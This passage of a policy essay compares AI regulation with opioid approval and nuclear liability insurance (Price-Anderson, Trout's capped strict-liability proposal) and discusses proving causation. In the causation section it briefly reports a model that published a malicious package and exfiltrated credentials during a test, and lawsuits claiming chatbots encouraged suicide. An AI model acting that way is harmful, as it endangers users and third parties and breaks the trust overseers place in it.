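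Some harms also move faster than any institution can respond. Kapoor and Narayanan often argue that AI will transform the economy slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. As they acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. The delay matters enormously when harm multiplies. If an outbreak doubles every three days, waiting 30 days before responding makes it about a thousand times larger:

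2^(30 ÷ 3) = 2^10 = 1,024

Waiting 60 days makes the outbreak about a million times larger, if enough people are left to infect. By contrast, in the NRC's simulations of reactor accidents, late notification at most slightly more than doubled the total dose.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, too fast for any emergency committee to meet. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and any computer that had it was safe. Resilience can therefore work against very fast harms, but only if the protection is already in place or responds automatically.

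That is harder in biology. Companies developed Covid vaccines fast, but the first authorisation in a Western country still came almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused at least 3 million deaths by the end of 2020. A few months of early access to an AI model would not have given everyone a vaccine. Screening DNA orders, improving ventilation and storing good masks could all help from the first day. But governments would have to pay for them without knowing whether an attack would ever come, and no amount of resilience would allow people to recover from extinction.

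Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. The few months gained from a restriction would be most valuable if someone used them to put protections in place, so licensing and resilience can support each other more than one would expect from the debate between their advocates.

### Opioid approval and its aftermath

Drug regulators have long approved products and then tried to control what people do with them. Gary Marcus recommended the FDA as a model for regulating AI, as did Afina and Lewis. The FDA's record with opioids is a warning of how much a careful review of a product can miss when the harm depends on what other people do with it.

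The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in December 1995. Its reviewers assessed how the body absorbed the drug, whether it relieved pain and which side effects patients had when they took it as directed. One of the main trials, in people with arthritis, lasted two weeks, although many patients later took the drug for years.

The original label said that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. No clinical trial had tested this. Anyone who crushed a tablet could get twelve hours' worth of oxycodone at once. The label told patients not to crush the tablets, and in 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, concluded that this warning might have taught people how to abuse the drug. The FDA removed the statement about slow absorption in 2001 and added a stronger warning.

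The review also didn't predict what doctors would do. Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer, promoted OxyContin heavily for ordinary chronic pain, and annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000. Some clinics sold prescriptions to almost anyone who paid. Patients gave away or sold tablets they didn't need, and in later federal surveys about half of the people who misused prescription painkillers got their latest supply from a friend or relative. Between 1999 and 2019, nearly 247,000 people in the United States died of overdoses involving prescription opioids of all kinds.

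A trial that follows patients who take a drug as directed cannot measure any of this, just as a test of an AI model cannot measure how many people want to attack someone. In 2017 a committee of the National Academies sensibly urged the FDA to consider an opioid's effects on patients' families and on people who obtain it illegally, as well as on patients, but this was 22 years after the approval.

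In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require risk management programmes. In 2012 the agency made manufacturers of long-acting opioids pay to train prescribers, but it did not require prescribers to attend. It wanted 60% of 320,000 prescribers to complete the training within four years. James Heyward and colleagues found in 2020 that only about 28% had done so after five years, and that the FDA still couldn't tell whether the programme had reduced misuse or overdoses.

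A stricter programme covered fast-acting fentanyl, which can kill someone who isn't already used to opioids. Doctors, pharmacies and most patients had to enrol. Researchers who examined the programme's assessments reported that about a third to a half of the patients were not used to opioids. The companies and the FDA had this evidence for years but made no substantial changes. An AI agency could also collect good reports and fail to act on them.

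In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version much harder to crush, and misuse of the drug fell. But William Evans and colleagues estimated that for each opioid death this prevented, there was one more death from heroin, because users switched to it. People who found one AI model's safeguards too strong could switch to another model even more easily.

Action against the intermediaries worked better, at least in one state. After Florida closed many of the clinics that sold prescriptions and restricted doctors from dispensing opioids, its rate of oxycodone deaths fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. The new tablets arrived at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the clinic closures. For AI, the closest equivalents are rules for the companies that sell DNA, host software or process payments. An agency that licenses only models would have no power to make such rules.

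### How the Price-Anderson system pays for reactor accidents

Insurance and liability can give companies a financial reason to prevent harm after approval, and can compensate people when prevention fails. In American nuclear power, both depend on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A serious accident could cost far more than a power company was worth, so companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability.

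The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures for a large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Private insurers of the plant | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
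| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. If one caused $2 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would share the rest equally:

($2 billion − $500 million) ÷ 95 ≈ $15.8 million per reactor

Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

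Victims claim compensation from the reactor's owner even if a supplier was at fault. After a severe release, the owner gives up most legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the Act caps the owner's liability at the total in the table. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the cap, and the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from.

No American accident has come close to the cap. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost the insurers about $71 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurance adjusters were already handing out money for living expenses when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. This response is good evidence that the system pays small claims quickly, but it has never had to pay a large one.

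Media reports put the damages from Fukushima at more than $90 billion, which would have exceeded the U.S. liability cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of pooled payments. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since the industry doesn't have to insure itself against its worst accidents. They can be right even if supporters are also right that without the cap there might be no reactors and no guaranteed fund for victims.

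The $16.3 billion cap depends on how many reactors are in the pool, how much cover insurers will sell and what Congress thinks owners can afford, not on how much radioactive material a reactor holds. A legislature could therefore set such a cap for AI without knowing how much harm a model could do.

### Cristian Trout's proposal for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting this system to the developers of the most advanced models. It would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law might define one by the cost, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer's liability would have three features:

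- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- It would be exclusive, so victims would claim only against the developer.
- It would have a cap, set well above what the developer could pay from its own assets.

Developers would have to carry insurance. Suppose a company worth $5 billion could reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1% by spending $100 million on safety. The expected saving to society is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it has, so its own expected saving is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend the $100 million. If it had to carry $20 billion of insurance, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the safety measure would lower its premium by about $200 million, which is more than the measure costs.

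The insurer would have to notice the improvement. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, model possible accidents and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do. The 2026 article reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the government estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers' accuracy is impressive if both figures refer to the same kind of accident. But their estimate was of how often accidents happen, and the harder question for AI is how large they could get.

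Reddy, in a blog post on nuclear insurance, objects that reactor designs changed slowly and physics constrained how they could fail, whereas AI models change rapidly and their failures are poorly understood. Trout replies in the 2026 article that insurers can test an AI model cheaply, which they could never do with a live reactor. Such tests can estimate how often safeguards fail, but they provide little evidence of how much the worst failure would cost. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout was answering, doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in ways that make developers safer.

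*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) builds on a standard list of conditions for insuring a risk, including a bounded maximum loss. Trout's cap would limit the insurer's loss but not the harm itself, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap. Trout argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful, though some people would consider less activity a benefit.

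The private market offers far less than $200 billion of cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports from conversations with insurers that some might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that there might be no sellers much above $500 million. A nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit. The article recommends requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover and preventing them from using insurance companies they own themselves. Ideally, they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could force insurers to share the risk.

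A small pool makes this difficult. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion by contributing $158 million each, but five AI developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise the same amount. An accident that frightened investors might also leave all five short of money at once. Trout and colleagues therefore add other layers, including a government backstop and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) also favours these bonds, as a way to push developers towards stricter safety standards. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance services, though he did much of this research before joining it.

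### Proving that the model caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove that a developer was careless, but victims would still have to prove that its model caused their losses. After a reactor accident, instruments can detect the release and officials know which plant it came from, but it is still hard to prove that radiation caused a particular cancer. With AI, it is often also unclear whether a model was involved at all, or which one.

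Trout's system would suit harm from AI agents well, because there will often be a record of what the agent did. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test, for example, Anthropic's records showed what the model had done and where the stolen credentials went. Other cases can be difficult even when they involve only one person talking to one chatbot. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers over chatbots that they said had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. A court in such a case has to decide what the person would have done without the chatbot.

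An attack by a person who used a model raises the same question on a larger scale. Let p₀ be the attacker's chance of success without the model and p₁ the chance with it. Among successful attackers who used the model, the share who succeeded because of it is:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

In American civil cases, the victim usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so this share would have to exceed 50%. The first two rows below use the hypothetical attack with a weapon from earlier, and the third uses the 2025 laboratory trial of novices.

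| Help from the model | Increase in the chance of success | Share of successes due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect plan | 2 times | 50% |
| Good advice on production | 10 times | 90% |
| Help with a typical laboratory task | 1.4 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 | 29%, with a range from none to 62% |

Victims of the attacker with the perfect plan would narrowly lose in court. Those in the last row would probably lose too, although better evidence could change the result. The calculation also treats attackers as interchangeable, whereas a court would want to know about the one who carried out the attack.

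Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model with published weights. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may clearly be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Exclusive liability would settle it by making the developer pay. That is simple for the patient, but it could leave the local company with too little reason to test its chatbot unless the developer could recover some of the money from that company. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability normally allows such recovery.

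Pooling solves part of the problem. If an attacker used three models and nobody could tell which one had helped cause the harm, a shared fund could pay without choosing between their developers, as reactor owners pay for accidents at plants they don't run. But a court or agency would still have to find that AI had helped cause the harm at all. Reddy suggests laws that presume causation in some cases and require developers to keep the records needed to decide this. For example, a developer might have to pay if its records showed that its model had helped with a key step, unless it could prove that the help made no difference. A developer that publishes its weights would have no such records, and one based abroad might never join the fund.

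Trout concedes that insurance does not work well for harm with no identifiable chain of causes. The causes of opioid harm were better documented than those of most AI harms are likely to be, through prescriptions, shipping records and death certificates. Even so, three drug distributors and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson did not finalise their settlement of up to $26 billion with states and local governments until 2022, 26 years after OxyContin went on sale.
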